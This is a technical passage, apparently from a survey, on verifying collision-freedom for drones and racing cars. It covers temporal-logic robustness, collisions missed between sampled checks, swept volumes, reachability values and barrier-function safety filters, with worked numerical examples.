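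Averaging over time addresses a different weakness, which is that the score depends only on the worst moment. A plain average is useless for detecting collisions, because the flight that misses the pole has an average clearance of 4.82 m and the flight that hits it has 4.81 m. The averaged measures that Halder and colleagues compare keep the sign correct, so a violated formula never gets a value of zero or more, but they understate the size of the violation. The flight through the pole has one bad sample among 101, so if each satisfied sample counts as zero, its 5 cm overlap shrinks to about half a millimetre. The same happens between clauses. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one clause is violated by 100 and another is satisfied by 0.1, and one such measure gives −50.

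One proposed measure keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum but changes the value of each predicate. It adds a term for how long a violation will last to the depth of the violation, with a weight w that sets how much duration counts relative to depth. This measure can distinguish a car that strays from its lane and returns from one that strays equally far and stays out, which the ordinary robustness value can't do. However, the result is no longer a distance. Duration alone isn't enough, because in a simulated intersection, a planner that used a purely time-based measure drove the car off the road and never brought it back.

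### Satisfying a formula in spite of noise

A plan can satisfy a formula exactly and still fail in flight. Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter that started at rest and had to enter a ball of radius 0.4 m, about 2.3 m away, within 4 seconds while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The larger obstacle blocked the straight line to the goal and overlapped part of it. The simulation treated the drone as a point, and random noise disturbed all eight numbers in its state. The drone had to satisfy the formula with a probability of at least 99.9%.

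Their method first calculates how far noise can push the drone from its planned path while a feedback controller steers it back. The result is a tube around the path that contains the whole flight with the required probability. The planner then makes the formula stricter by enlarging each obstacle and shrinking the goal by the tube's radius. If the planned path satisfies the stricter formula, every flight inside the tube satisfies the original one. Ma and colleagues prove this for each of the operators "always", "eventually", "until", "and" and "or".

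They compared three methods on the quadcopter task and on the task with three discs in order:

| Method | Three discs in order | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without a margin, then follow the plan | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| Plan again at every step, without a margin | 21.8% | 77.6% |
| Plan with the margin, then follow the plan | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of noisy flights that satisfied the formula. A failed flight may have hit an obstacle or missed the goal, so 50.0% does not mean that half the drones crashed. The planner without a margin probably does so badly because its objective minimises control effort and does not reward keeping away from obstacles. Its path can run along the edge of an obstacle or only just reach the goal, so a small disturbance is enough to violate the formula.

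The 100% comes from 10,000 simulated flights, or rollouts. Since none failed, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%, which is within the permitted 0.1%, at least for the kind of noise simulated. Ma and colleagues state this number of flights only for their own method, but a few hundred flights would be enough to reveal gaps as large as those in the table.

They evaluate the formula at moments 0.05 seconds apart, which makes 81 moments in a 4-second flight, and give no finer rate for checking the rollouts. Their proof covers continuous time, but it assumes that the planned path satisfies the stricter formula at every instant, and the planner enforces that only at the 81 moments. This drone flies at roughly half a metre per second, so it moves a few centimetres between checks. At 20 m/s it would move a metre, and checks at these moments alone could miss a collision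 with the pole. Some methods, including that of Das and colleagues, also enforce a formula between samples.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every clause. Halder and colleagues consider a car whose lane is blocked by a broken-down vehicle. It can't make progress without leaving the lane. They rank three rules, with collision avoidance first, then progress, then staying in the lane, and compare trajectories on the highest-ranked rule. Lower rules matter only in a tie. This is a *lexicographic* order, like that of words in a dictionary. Their five example trajectories, from best to worst, have these costs:

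| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes it but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A car that stays behind the obstacle ranks above one that hits it, but below every car that gets past without a collision. This is because the penalty for a rule is zero for every trajectory that satisfies it. If the planner ranked trajectories by clearance instead, extra centimetres of clearance would always outweigh progress, and a car parked far from everything would again rank first.

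With exact costs, strict ranking puts a trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 ahead of one with 3.006 and 2, so a difference of 0.001 on the first rule outweighs a difference of 98 on the second. To avoid this, Halder and colleagues group costs into a few levels, shown as whole numbers in the table. Grouping can reverse the order that exact costs would give. The trajectory that gets furthest would rank first on its exact progress cost, but rounding removes its small lead and the lane rule puts it third.

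Whole-number levels also let the planner combine the three costs into one number, which is 32 times the collision cost plus 4 times the progress cost plus the lane cost. The progress cost is at most 6 and the lane cost at most 3, so a trajectory without a collision scores at most 27, while any collision scores at least 32. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, planning with a combined number of this kind took 0.38 seconds on average. Optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios.

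Silano and colleagues use a simpler ranking for their drone. When a disturbance forces it to replan, the new path back to the original one has to satisfy only the safety-critical clauses, not the ones about comfort.

Besides ranking the rules to determine which one gives way, the designer must choose how many levels of satisfaction each rule has. In their traffic tests, Halder and colleagues give collision avoidance only two levels, satisfied and violated. If every available trajectory ends in contact, a light scrape and a head-on crash therefore violate the collision rule equally, and the planner chooses between them using lower-ranked rules such as keeping to the lane.

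## Collisions between the moments that are checked

The formula □[0,T] (h(x(t)) > 0) requires the clearance to be positive at every instant, but a simulator computes it only at separate moments. An *inter-sample collision* begins and ends between two consecutive moments. The record of such a flight contains only positive clearances, so anyone who relies on it will count the flight as safe.

A simulator can easily miss a collision between checks when the drone flies towards the pole at 20 m/s. The drone's centre must stay out of a disc of radius 0.20 m around the pole's axis. If it flies straight through the axis, it is in collision for 0.40 m of its path, or 20 milliseconds. With ten checks a second, the drone moves 2 m between checks. If the timing of the checks is random, the simulator detects the collision in only 0.40/2 = 20% of passes. In the worst case, the drone is 1 m in front of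 the axis at one check and 1 m behind it at the next. The smallest recorded clearance is then 0.80 m, while the true smallest is −0.20 m.

At 100 checks a second the points are 0.20 m apart, so at least one lands in the disc on a direct pass, but the checks can still miss a graze. A line y metres from the axis crosses the disc for 2√(0.04 − y²) metres, which is less than 0.20 m when y is more than 0.173 m. At y = 0.19 m, the drone overlaps the pole by up to 1 cm, and the checks detect this in 62% of passes. If colliding lines are equally likely to pass at any distance up to 0.20 m from the axis, 100 checks a second miss about 4% of collisions and 10 checks a second miss 84%.

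When a drone has to reach a goal, gaps between checks can make a successful flight count as a failure, as *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) points out. A drone that has to visit a ball of radius 0.5 m can do so between two checks and get no credit. At 20 m/s and ten checks a second, this happens in half of all passes through the centre. A planner that relies on the checks must then slow the drone down or adjust its timing, which reduces speed but not safety.

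### A margin for the unchecked moments

The simplest fix is to require extra clearance at each check. Suppose the clearance never changes faster than L metres per second and the checks are Δt seconds apart. Every moment of the flight is then within Δt/2 of a check, so the clearance at that moment is at least the clearance at the nearest check minus LΔt/2. If every checked clearance is at least LΔt/2, the clearance never becomes negative. It can still reach zero, so ruling out touching takes a slightly larger margin.

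For a round drone and a fixed obstacle, L is the drone's top speed, because moving the drone by 1 cm changes its distance to the obstacle by at most 1 cm. For two vehicles, L is the sum of their top speeds.

| Situation | L | Margin at 10 checks a second | Margin at 100 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car near a wall | 2.4 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.012 m |
| Drone at 20 m/s near a pole | 20 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.10 m |
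| Drone at 28.23 m/s near a pole | 28.23 m/s | 1.41 m | 0.14 m |
| Two drones at 20 m/s, head-on | 40 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.20 m |

Turning also changes the clearance of a body that isn't round. A box with the Delft drone's dimensions has corners 0.21 m from its centre. At 1,700 degrees a second, the limit in that drone's simulator, the corners move at about 6 m/s relative to the centre. The designer has to add this speed to L.

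Using the sum of the top speeds gives a far larger margin than necessary when one drone follows another. If their velocities differ by 5 m/s at a check and each can accelerate at up to 20 m/s², they can approach each other by at most 5 × 0.05 + ½ × 40 × 0.05² = 0.30 m in the 0.05 seconds before or after the check. A margin of 0.30 m is therefore enough at ten checks a second, compared with 2 m for the general rule. This calculation requires both velocities and a reliable limit on each drone's acceleration.

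A large margin can make a gate impossible to pass under the rule. When a drone of radius 0.15 m is exactly in the middle of a gate with a 1.5 m opening, its clearance is 0.60 m. At 20 m/s and ten checks a second, the margin is 1.00 m, so a check in the plane of the gate rejects even a centred flight. The flight passes only if the checks on both sides fall at least 0.87 m from that plane, which happens in about one pass in eight. For a centred flight to pass whatever the timing, the margin must be at most 0.60 m, which requires 17 checks a second. Below about 5.6 checks a second, no flight can pass, because no timing gives every check enough clearance.

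Much of this loss comes from judging each check on its own. Between two successive checks with clearances h₁ and h₂, the clearance cannot fall below (h₁ + h₂ − LΔt)/2. There is therefore no collision between them if h₁ + h₂ is at least LΔt, which is 2 m at ten checks a second. A centred flight through the gate passes this test at that rate, whatever the timing of the checks. For example, if the clearance is 0.60 m at a check in the plane of the gate, it is 1.99 m at the next. The test still rejects some safe flights, including the one that misses the pole by 5 cm, which fails even at 100 checks a second.

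A simulator can also vary the time between checks. If the clearance is h at one check, no collision is possible for the next h/L seconds. The simulator can therefore wait 0.49 seconds before the next check when the drone is 10 m from the pole's axis, but only 2.5 milliseconds when the drone is 5 cm from touching the pole. Most of the computation then goes into the parts of the flight close to obstacles.

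*Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that generates flights for several quadcopters from an STL formula. Its optimiser chooses only one waypoint for each second of flight, and a fixed calculation turns the waypoints into a detailed path. The optimiser checks this path at 50-millisecond intervals against a stricter version of the formula. If the path satisfies the stricter version at those moments, it is guaranteed to satisfy the original at every instant. Under the LΔt/2 rule, checks 50 milliseconds apart would require an extra 2.5 cm of clearance for each metre per second of speed, or 0.5 m at 20 m/s. The planner also keeps the path within preset limits on velocity and acceleration, so that the drones' ordinary controllers can follow it. Pant and colleagues planned in real time for up to two drones and in simulation for up to 16.

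The guarantee from any such margin depends on L. If a gust pushes the drone beyond its assumed top speed, or a rival is faster than expected, the margin is too small. The margin also reduces the usable space, and halving it to recover some of that space doubles the number of checks to compute.

### Swept volumes

The *swept volume* is the region that a body passes through between two checks. If this region touches no fixed obstacle, the body had no collision in that interval, however long it was.

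The swept volume of a disc moving in a straight line is a strip with rounded ends. To test it against the pole, a program finds the shortest distance from the pole's axis to the line segment between the two recorded positions of the drone's centre, and subtracts 0.20 m. For the direct pass, with checks 1 m in front of the axis and 1 m behind it, this correctly gives −0.20 m.

The test is exact only if the drone flies in a straight line between checks. If its acceleration is at most a, it can stray from that line by at most aΔt²/8, which is 2.5 cm for a = 20 m/s² and ten checks a second. Enlarging the pole by 2.5 cm therefore restores the guarantee, whereas the LΔt/2 rule required 1 m. The allowance is proportional to the square of the interval, so at 100 checks a second it is only 0.25 mm.

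Checks against other moving obstacles must account for time, because two drones can pass through the same place at different times. Suppose two drones cross at right angles at 20 m/s, and the second reaches the crossing point 0.05 seconds after the first. Their swept volumes over the 0.1 seconds between checks can overlap, even though their centres never come closer than 0.71 m, which leaves 0.41 m between the drones. A program can avoid this false alarm by sweeping one drone along its path relative to the other. Because both drones can accelerate, the allowance at ten checks a second doubles to 5 cm.

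Rotation makes the calculation harder because a turning box sweeps out a region with curved sides, which the formulas of Kheterpal and colleagues don't cover. For a racing car in a bend, a designer would usually have to enclose that region in a simpler, slightly larger one, and would then reject some safe trajectories.

### Curves that stay among their control points

A planner can choose the shape of the path, so it can use curves that are easy to bound. A *Bézier curve* is a smooth curve defined by a few points, called control points. With three control points c₀, c₁ and c₂, it is

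B(τ) = (1 − τ)²·c₀ + 2τ(1 − τ)·c₁ + τ²·c₂, for τ from 0 to 1.

The three weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so every point of the curve is a weighted average of the control points. The curve therefore stays inside their *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains them, which for three points is a triangle. If the triangle is clear of obstacles, the whole curve is too, so the planner can cover every moment along it with one check.

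The hull can be much larger than the curve. Suppose a slower drone swerves around the pole along a curve with control points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), in metres. If it takes half a second, its acceleration is 16 m/s², which is within its limit. It comes within 0.50 m of the pole's axis, so its clearance is 0.30 m. But the hull is a triangle whose base runs through the pole, so the test rejects the path. The planner can split the curve in the middle into two shorter Bézier curves, each with its own control points. The two new triangles stay 0.45 m from the axis, so the test now accepts the path and guarantees a clearance of 0.25 m. Further splits would bring this figure closer to 0.30 m, but there would be more shapes to check.

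In *Flatness-based Quadcopter Trajectory Planning and Tracking with Continuous-time Safety Guarantees*, Freire and Xu use B-splines, which join many polynomial pieces smoothly. The velocity and acceleration along a B-spline are also B-splines, so the planner can limit them at every instant by limiting their control points. A quadcopter's path and its derivatives determine its thrust and, for a given heading, its tilt, so limits on control points can also keep thrust, tilt and turning rates within bounds.

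Their planner relies on other software to first find a corridor of overlapping convex regions without obstacles, and it requires the control points of each piece to lie in the matching region. The guarantee therefore holds only if the corridor is actually free of obstacles. The planner also rules out some flights that the drone could make. For instance, it replaces the minimum thrust with a minimum vertical acceleration, because a limit of that form is easier to optimise. This excludes upside-down flight, which gave Fork and Borrelli their fastest vertical figure-eight.

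Keeping two moving drones apart takes more space and computing time. Yuan and Liu (2025), in *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan Bézier paths for several drones at once from an STL formula. For each segment of the flight, the distance between the centres of the two hulls, added up along the coordinate axes, must exceed the combined distance that the two drones travel from one end of the segment to the other, plus further margins. Two drones flying side by side at 20 m/s with 0.1-second segments each travel 2 m per segment, so the rule would keep them more than 4 m apart even though they never approach each other. Yuan and Liu acknowledge that the rule is restrictive but consider this manageable, and their drones fly at no more than 3 m/s along each axis. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of drones. In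 a simple scene with one obstacle and one goal, planning took 0.16 seconds for two drones and 54 seconds for six.

### Boxes that enclose the motion

A program can enclose a drone's path even when the path comes from a learned policy instead of a chosen Bézier curve. It does this by calculating with ranges of numbers, known as intervals. At each step, it computes a box that contains every state the drone could be in at any time until the next check.

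Suppose the drone is flying forwards at exactly 20 m/s at one check, and its acceleration is unknown but at most 20 m/s² along each axis. During the 0.1 seconds before the next check, its forward speed stays between 18 and 22 m/s and its sideways speed between −2 and 2 m/s. Multiplying these ranges by 0.1 seconds shows that the drone moves at most 2.2 m forwards and 0.2 m to either side. If the region it can reach stays clear of the enlarged pole, no permitted acceleration can cause a collision before the next check.

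When the rate of change depends on the state, as it does for a car in a bend, the program has to start with a trial box. It computes every rate of change possible inside the box and checks that none can carry the state out of the box within the step. If one can, the program tries a larger box or a shorter step. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the stated bounds, and also covers rounding errors if the program always rounds outwards.

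The boxes tend to be too big. The drone in the example can drift at most ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.10 m sideways, because it takes time to build up a sideways speed of 2 m/s. Interval arithmetic loses this connection between speed and position and doubles the figure. Rotation causes a similar loss. An upright box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees has sides 41% longer than the square's. If a program draws a new box after every turn of 45 degrees and then rotates that box, the sides are 16 times as long after a full circle, even though the real square is back where it started. More elaborate shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute.

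### A running total of violations

An optimiser can also treat the rule as part of the motion. It adds one number to the drone's state, ξ, which starts at zero and grows whenever the clearance is negative:

dξ/dt = min(h(x(t)), 0)².

The right-hand side is zero while the drone is clear of every obstacle and positive while it overlaps one. Because ξ never decreases, later safe flight cannot cancel an earlier collision. If ξ is still zero at the end, the clearance was never negative. The optimiser therefore has to control only the final value of ξ. The square makes the rate change smoothly at contact, which suits gradient-based methods.

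Uzun and Açıkmeşe use such added states to build a planner for continuous-time STL formulas. The optimiser chooses the state and commands directly at certain moments, called *nodes*. Between nodes, the commands change linearly and the program integrates the equations of motion, including those for the added states. For "always", an added state accumulates squared violations, as above. For "eventually", another grows only while the drone is inside the region it has to visit, so a visit counts even if it happens between two nodes.

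Their main example is a simulated quadcopter that starts at rest, visits two moving balls of radius 0.5 m, passes through three moving doorways and stops in a finish zone. Each doorway is a 2 m gap in a barrier 1 m thick and slides sideways over a range of 6 m at up to 3 m/s. The quadcopter's speed limit is 20 m/s. The optimiser uses 32 nodes and can change the flight time, which it reduced from an initial guess of 10 seconds to 7.325 seconds.

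The 31 intervals between the 32 nodes are not equal, since the optimiser can stretch or shorten each one. If they were equal, each would last 0.236 seconds, and a drone at the speed limit would cover 4.7 m in that time. The far side of the second barrier is only 4 m beyond the near side of the first, so the drone could pass through both barriers between two nodes. The LΔt/2 margin would be 2.4 m even if the doorways stood still. Each doorway has at most 1 m of room on either side of the drone's centre, so that margin would reject any node in a doorway.

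In the flight that Uzun and Açıkmeşe report, the drone crossed the barriers much more slowly than this. It passed the doorways at about 3.79, 4.98 and 6.38 seconds, averaging between 2 and 2.5 m/s in the direction through the barriers. With equal intervals, at least one node would probably have fallen inside each barrier. But the drone also had to move at least 9.2 m sideways between the second and third doorways, or about 1.5 m per interval. It could have clipped the edge of a doorway between two nodes, and checks at the nodes alone would have missed the collision.

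They report that the final trajectory avoids the barriers throughout, but the optimisation doesn't strictly force this. The accumulated violation is a weighted term in the objective, alongside the flight time and the reward for visiting the balls, so an optimiser could in principle produce a trajectory with a small overlap if that shortened the flight. The rule also treats the drone as a point, so a designer would have to narrow the doorways by the drone's radius on each side.

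The added state ξ also relies on the numerical integration between nodes. A program integrates in small substeps and evaluates the clearance only at certain points in each. If a collision starts and ends between two of these points, ξ stays at zero. A missed collision is therefore still possible, but less likely than with checks only at the nodes, because these points are closer together.

The designer chooses how fine this grid is. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, leave out the added states and evaluate the STL formula at the substeps. They call the result exact up to the accuracy of the numerical integration. In their example, a simulated drone must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station and never exceed 10 m/s. The flight lasts 10.76 seconds and has five nodes, with ten substeps in each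 interval, so the substeps are 0.27 seconds apart. At 10 m/s the drone travels 2.7 m in that time. If the formula had included the pole, a collision could easily have fallen between two substeps, however accurately the program computed the states at the substeps. The drone could also break the speed limit between substeps. It can accelerate at up to about 11 m/s², so by the LΔt/2 rule it could exceed the limit by as much as 1.4 m/s.

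### Tolerances and tracking errors

A numerical optimiser rarely reaches exactly zero, so it accepts any final value of ξ below some small tolerance. Such a tolerance can hide a visible collision. Suppose the greatest overlap during the flight is D. The clearance changes by at most L per second, so the overlap takes at least D/L seconds to build up and as long to disappear. It therefore adds at least 2D³/(3L) to ξ. If the optimiser accepts values up to ε, all that follows is

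D ≤ (3Lε/2)^(1/3).

With L = 20 m/s and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ m²·s, the overlap can be up to 3.1 cm. A direct pass through the pole adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to ξ and fails clearly, but a graze 1.5 cm deep stays below the tolerance and passes. The possible overlap scales with the cube root of the tolerance, so a tolerance a thousand times smaller reduces it only tenfold, to 3.1 mm. Adding a buffer is easier, so that ξ grows as soon as the clearance falls below 3.1 cm. Uzun and Açıkmeşe also recommend a small buffer for obstacles, because the full version of their formula contains an approximation.

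The optimiser also satisfies the equations of motion only to within a tolerance. It computes the flight in separate pieces, and the end of one piece may not quite match the start of the next. This small jump in the planned position can carry the drone past the corner of an obstacle without any recorded position overlapping the obstacle.

Even if a planned path is safe at every instant, the drone may not follow it exactly. Freire and Xu add a controller that keeps the drone within a fixed distance of the path along each axis. If this distance is 0.10 m, the drone can be up to 0.17 m away diagonally, so the planner has to narrow the corridor or enlarge the obstacles to match. Their proof assumes that the controller updates its commands continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a short time, during which the drone can drift beyond the proven limit. They cite a modified controller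 from other work that accounts for this.

The required margin can be large. Yuan and Liu prove a tracking error of at most 0.61 m for their drones and add 0.20 m for the drone's size and other physical needs. The total of 0.81 m exceeds the 0.75 m from the centre of a 1.5 m gate to its frame, so their planner could not send a drone through such a gate until later in a flight, when the error bound has shrunk. The bound also applies only if the drone starts close enough to the planned motion. Of 5,000 random starts, each within 0.2 m of the plan along every axis and with small errors in speed and orientation, 32% were close enough. Looser conditions admitted 52% but raised the bound to 0.69 m.

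### What no algorithm can decide

Finer checks and better bounds settle many cases, but no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system that starts in one given set of states ever reaches another, such as the unsafe set. The problem is *undecidable* in this sense even for a point in three-dimensional space that moves at constant velocity and switches to another constant velocity whenever it crosses certain flat boundaries.

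The proof uses the moving point as a computer. The digits of the point's coordinates store the computer's memory, and each circuit through the boundaries carries out one step of a program. The system can be designed so that the point enters a chosen region if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the point will enter the region could therefore predict whether any given program will stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

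This construction needs unlimited time and coordinates with unlimited precision, but a race ends after a few laps, and small disturbances would soon corrupt the digits of the coordinates. One difficulty remains even for a short flight from a single known state. Suppose the drone just touches the pole as it passes, so the smallest clearance is exactly zero. A program that computes the clearance to within 1 mm, or even a thousandth of a millimetre, gets a range that includes both positive and negative values, and no amount of extra precision helps. If the true clearance is anything other than zero, a sufficiently precise calculation will show its sign.

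A program can use over-approximation to rule out a collision without finding exactly which states the vehicle can reach. It computes a region that contains all of those states and possibly others, such as a swept volume with an allowance, a hull of control points or an interval box. If the region doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the vehicle cannot collide. If they overlap, the vehicle may collide or the region may be too large, and the program has to try again with smaller steps or tighter shapes. To prove that a collision happens, the program needs a trajectory whose clearance is certainly negative at some moment. For a neural policy, the region must also allow for every command the network could output.

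A designer can guarantee an answer by accepting slightly less precision. The program then returns either "no collision" or "a collision would be possible if every obstacle were 1 cm larger". When the true smallest clearance is between zero and 1 cm, both answers are correct and the program may return either. A sufficiently fine calculation can always establish one of the two for a flight of limited length with known equations of motion and bounded disturbances, but the computing time may be impractical, especially when the state has many dimensions. The drone that just touches the pole would get the second answer, and a designer who wanted the first would have to move its path at least 1 cm further away.

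## Not yet colliding and still able to avoid it

A drone 2 m from the pole's axis and flying towards it at 20 m/s has a clearance of 1.80 m, but it can no longer avoid the pole. It is in an *inevitable collision state*, in which the vehicle hasn't collided yet but every manoeuvre available to it ends in a collision. An agent that must never collide has to stay out of these states as well as the unsafe set.

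### Braking and swerving

If the drone brakes at its maximum of 20 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 20) = 10 m to stop from 20 m/s, so its centre must be more than 10.20 m from the pole's axis when it starts braking. If it starts braking at 10 m, it hits the pole at 2.8 m/s.

Swerving takes much less room. In t seconds, the drone can get at most ½ × 20 × t² = 10t² metres away from where it would have been without accelerating. If it starts d metres from the axis and doesn't accelerate, it reaches the axis after d/20 seconds. To miss the pole, it must be more than 0.20 m from the axis at that moment. Moving 0.20 m takes 0.141 seconds, in which the drone would otherwise fly 2.83 m. No command can prevent a collision from any closer, and from exactly 2.83 m the drone can at best graze the pole, by accelerating almost straight sideways.

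| Speed | Distance from the axis needed to brake | Distance from the axis needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.83 m | 0.71 m |
| 10 m/s | 2.70 m | 1.41 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.20 m | 2.83 m |
| 28.23 m/s | 20.12 m | 3.99 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows linearly, so braking in a straight line is the best option below about 2.8 m/s.

Suppose a wall that extends 5 m to either side of the flight path replaces the pole. At 20 m/s, the drone would need 14.4 m to get round the end by accelerating sideways. Braking takes less distance, but the drone's centre must be more than 10.15 m from the wall when braking starts. With 5 m of clearance, the drone can still avoid the pole but not the wall.

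The vehicle's limits matter just as much. If the drone could accelerate at only 10 m/s², it would need 4.00 m to swerve and 20.20 m to brake for the pole. At 20 m/s, a reaction delay of 40 milliseconds adds 0.80 m to either distance. Some vehicles cannot both swerve and brake. The F1/10 car of Ivanov and colleagues has a fixed throttle, so it can avoid a wall ahead only by turning. With a wheelbase of 0.33 m and 15 degrees of steering, such a car has a turning radius of 1.23 m and must start to turn at least that far from the wall. If it could brake at 5 m/s², it would need only 0.58 m to stop from 2.4 m/s.

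The set of states to avoid therefore depends on the obstacle's shape and on the vehicle's speed, actuator limits and available manoeuvres, so a single minimum distance cannot describe it.

### Sets that a policy never leaves

A vehicle that can still avoid a collision will crash if its policy doesn't take the action needed to avoid it. A drone 5 m from the pole can swerve, but it will crash under a policy that only brakes. To show that a policy is safe, a designer needs an *invariant set*, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, as long as it follows that policy. If the invariant set contains every starting state and doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the vehicle never collides.

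Full braking gives a simple example. Consider the states in which the drone flies straight at the pole at speed v and has enough room to stop, so h(x) ≥ v²/40. While the drone brakes at 20 m/s², its clearance and stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h(x) − v²/40 stays constant and the drone remains in this set until it stops. As before, ruling out touching takes a small extra margin.

The states from which some manoeuvre would avoid the pole form a larger set, which also includes the state where the drone is 5 m away and about to swerve. This set is the largest collision-free set that any policy can make invariant. Computing it requires considering every possible manoeuvre.

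### The best achievable worst clearance

The robustness value of "never collide" was the smallest clearance along a given trajectory. The *Hamilton-Jacobi value* is the largest such number that the vehicle can still achieve from its present state:

V(x) = max over manoeuvres of (min over time of h(x(t))).

If V(x) is positive, some manoeuvre avoids every collision. If the vehicle isn't yet colliding but V(x) is zero or negative, a collision is inevitable, at least if touching counts as a collision. For the drone flying straight at the pole at 20 m/s, V = d²/40 − 0.20, where d is its distance from the pole's axis in metres, up to 20 m.

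| Distance from the axis | Clearance h | Value V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.80 m | 2.30 m |
| 5 m | 4.80 m | 0.425 m |
| 2.83 m | 2.63 m | 0 m |
| 2 m | 1.80 m | −0.10 m |

At 2 m, even the best manoeuvre leaves the drone overlapping the pole by 10 cm in the simulator.

A formula like this exists only for very simple cases. In general, a program calculates V step by step from

V(x) = min{h(x), max over commands u of V(x′)},

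where x′ is the state one time step after command u. The worst clearance from now on is either the present clearance or the worst clearance from the next state on, whichever is smaller, and the vehicle chooses the command that makes the latter as large as possible. The program starts with V = h everywhere and applies the rule repeatedly. After each pass, V takes account of collisions one step further into the future. In continuous time, the rule becomes a differential equation of a type named after the mathematicians Hamilton and Jacobi.

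The classical method stores V on a grid of states, which becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 points per dimension, a car described by four numbers needs 10⁸ grid points, and the simulated Delft drone, described by 17, would need 10³⁴. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at four or five dimensions.

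Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. Chen and colleagues use a version of the rule that an earlier study adapted to reinforcement learning:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·min{h(x), max over u of V(x′)}.

With the discount factor γ slightly below 1, repeated updates converge to a single answer from any starting guess, because each update shrinks the difference between two guesses by at least the factor γ. However, discounting can overestimate the value of states from which a collision is unavoidable. If the present clearance is 1.80 m and the next state's value is −0.10 m, γ = 0.9 gives 0.09 m, which wrongly indicates that the vehicle can escape. With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.08 m, which has the right sign, but the same error can add up over many steps.

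### Learning the value from camera images

Chen and colleagues applied this method to Learn-to-Race, a racing simulator with copies of real tracks. Their agent received only the car's speed and images from a camera on the car. One policy learned to drive fast, and a second learned to keep the car safe. A network called the safety critic estimated the value V for each command the fast policy proposed. If the estimate fell below a margin of 3 m, the safe policy took over. The margin is roughly a car's length because the critic measured distance from the rear axle.

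The training program needed the distance to the edge of the track at every step, but not equations of motion. It learned the critic from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state.

For comparison, they built a fixed safety controller from a simple car model that ignores tyre slip. Unlike the camera-based agent, it received the car's exact position and heading. Each test drive was one lap of a 3.8 km copy of the Thruxton circuit and ended early if the car left the track, hit something or stopped making progress. Random driving covered over 80% of the lap when the fixed controller intervened at a margin of 4.2 m or more, compared with 0.5% without it.

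The fixed controller also helped a learning agent at first. Early in training, the agent covered close to 80% of the lap with the controller and slightly more than 5% without it. But the controller braked so hard whenever safety was in doubt that the car averaged less than 10 km/h. As the agent learned to drive faster, it covered less of the lap. The controller responded to danger by braking fully and steering towards the centre line, which was supposed to be optimal but made the faster car lose grip and spin.

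The learned safety policy recovered more smoothly, and the agent that used it outperformed the others. The results are averages over five training runs. The agent still failed at times, and its speed was far below the 237 km/h average of the record lap at the real Thruxton.

In a separate test on two small problems with known answers, the Hamilton-Jacobi update rule separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly. Two alternatives did worse, but they learned only from a "failed" or "not failed" signal, while the Hamilton-Jacobi rule learned from distances. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that safety is no longer guaranteed when a network's estimate replaces the exact value. If the estimate is too high in a state where failure is already unavoidable, the safe policy takes over too late.

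### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* offers a way to keep a vehicle in an invariant set without calculating V everywhere. Let b(x) be a function that is zero or positive exactly on the set. The barrier condition limits how fast b may fall:

db/dt ≥ −α·b(x),

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the set, b is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, where b = 0, it may not fall at all. If b starts at b₀, the condition implies that b is at least b₀·e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

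A safety filter can enforce this condition on any policy, including a neural network. At each moment, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own. If every state in the set has a permitted command, the vehicle stays in the set.

The clearance h looks like an obvious choice for b, but it doesn't work for the drone. As the drone flies at the pole, dh/dt = −v whatever its acceleration is at that moment. The filter can change only the acceleration, so it may find that the clearance is falling too fast and have no command that changes this at once. The barrier function has to include speed, as in

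b(x) = h(x) − v²/40,

which is the clearance minus the stopping distance. If u is the forward acceleration, b changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/20), and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 20·(αb/v − 1).

Suppose the drone has 15 m of clearance at 20 m/s, so b = 5 m. With α = 1 per second, it has to brake at 15 m/s² or more (u ≤ −15 m/s²). With α = 2 it has to brake at 10 m/s² or more, and with α = 4 it can keep its speed for now. When b reaches zero, it has to brake at the full 20 m/s², whatever α is. A small α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

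This barrier function considers only braking. Its value is negative when the drone is 5 m from the pole, so a filter built on it rules out late swerves that the drone could make safely. A negative value therefore doesn't show that a collision is inevitable, although a positive value can guarantee that one is avoidable.

### Caution and speed in overtaking

A controller that issues commands at fixed intervals uses a discrete version of the condition:

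b(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)·b(xₖ).

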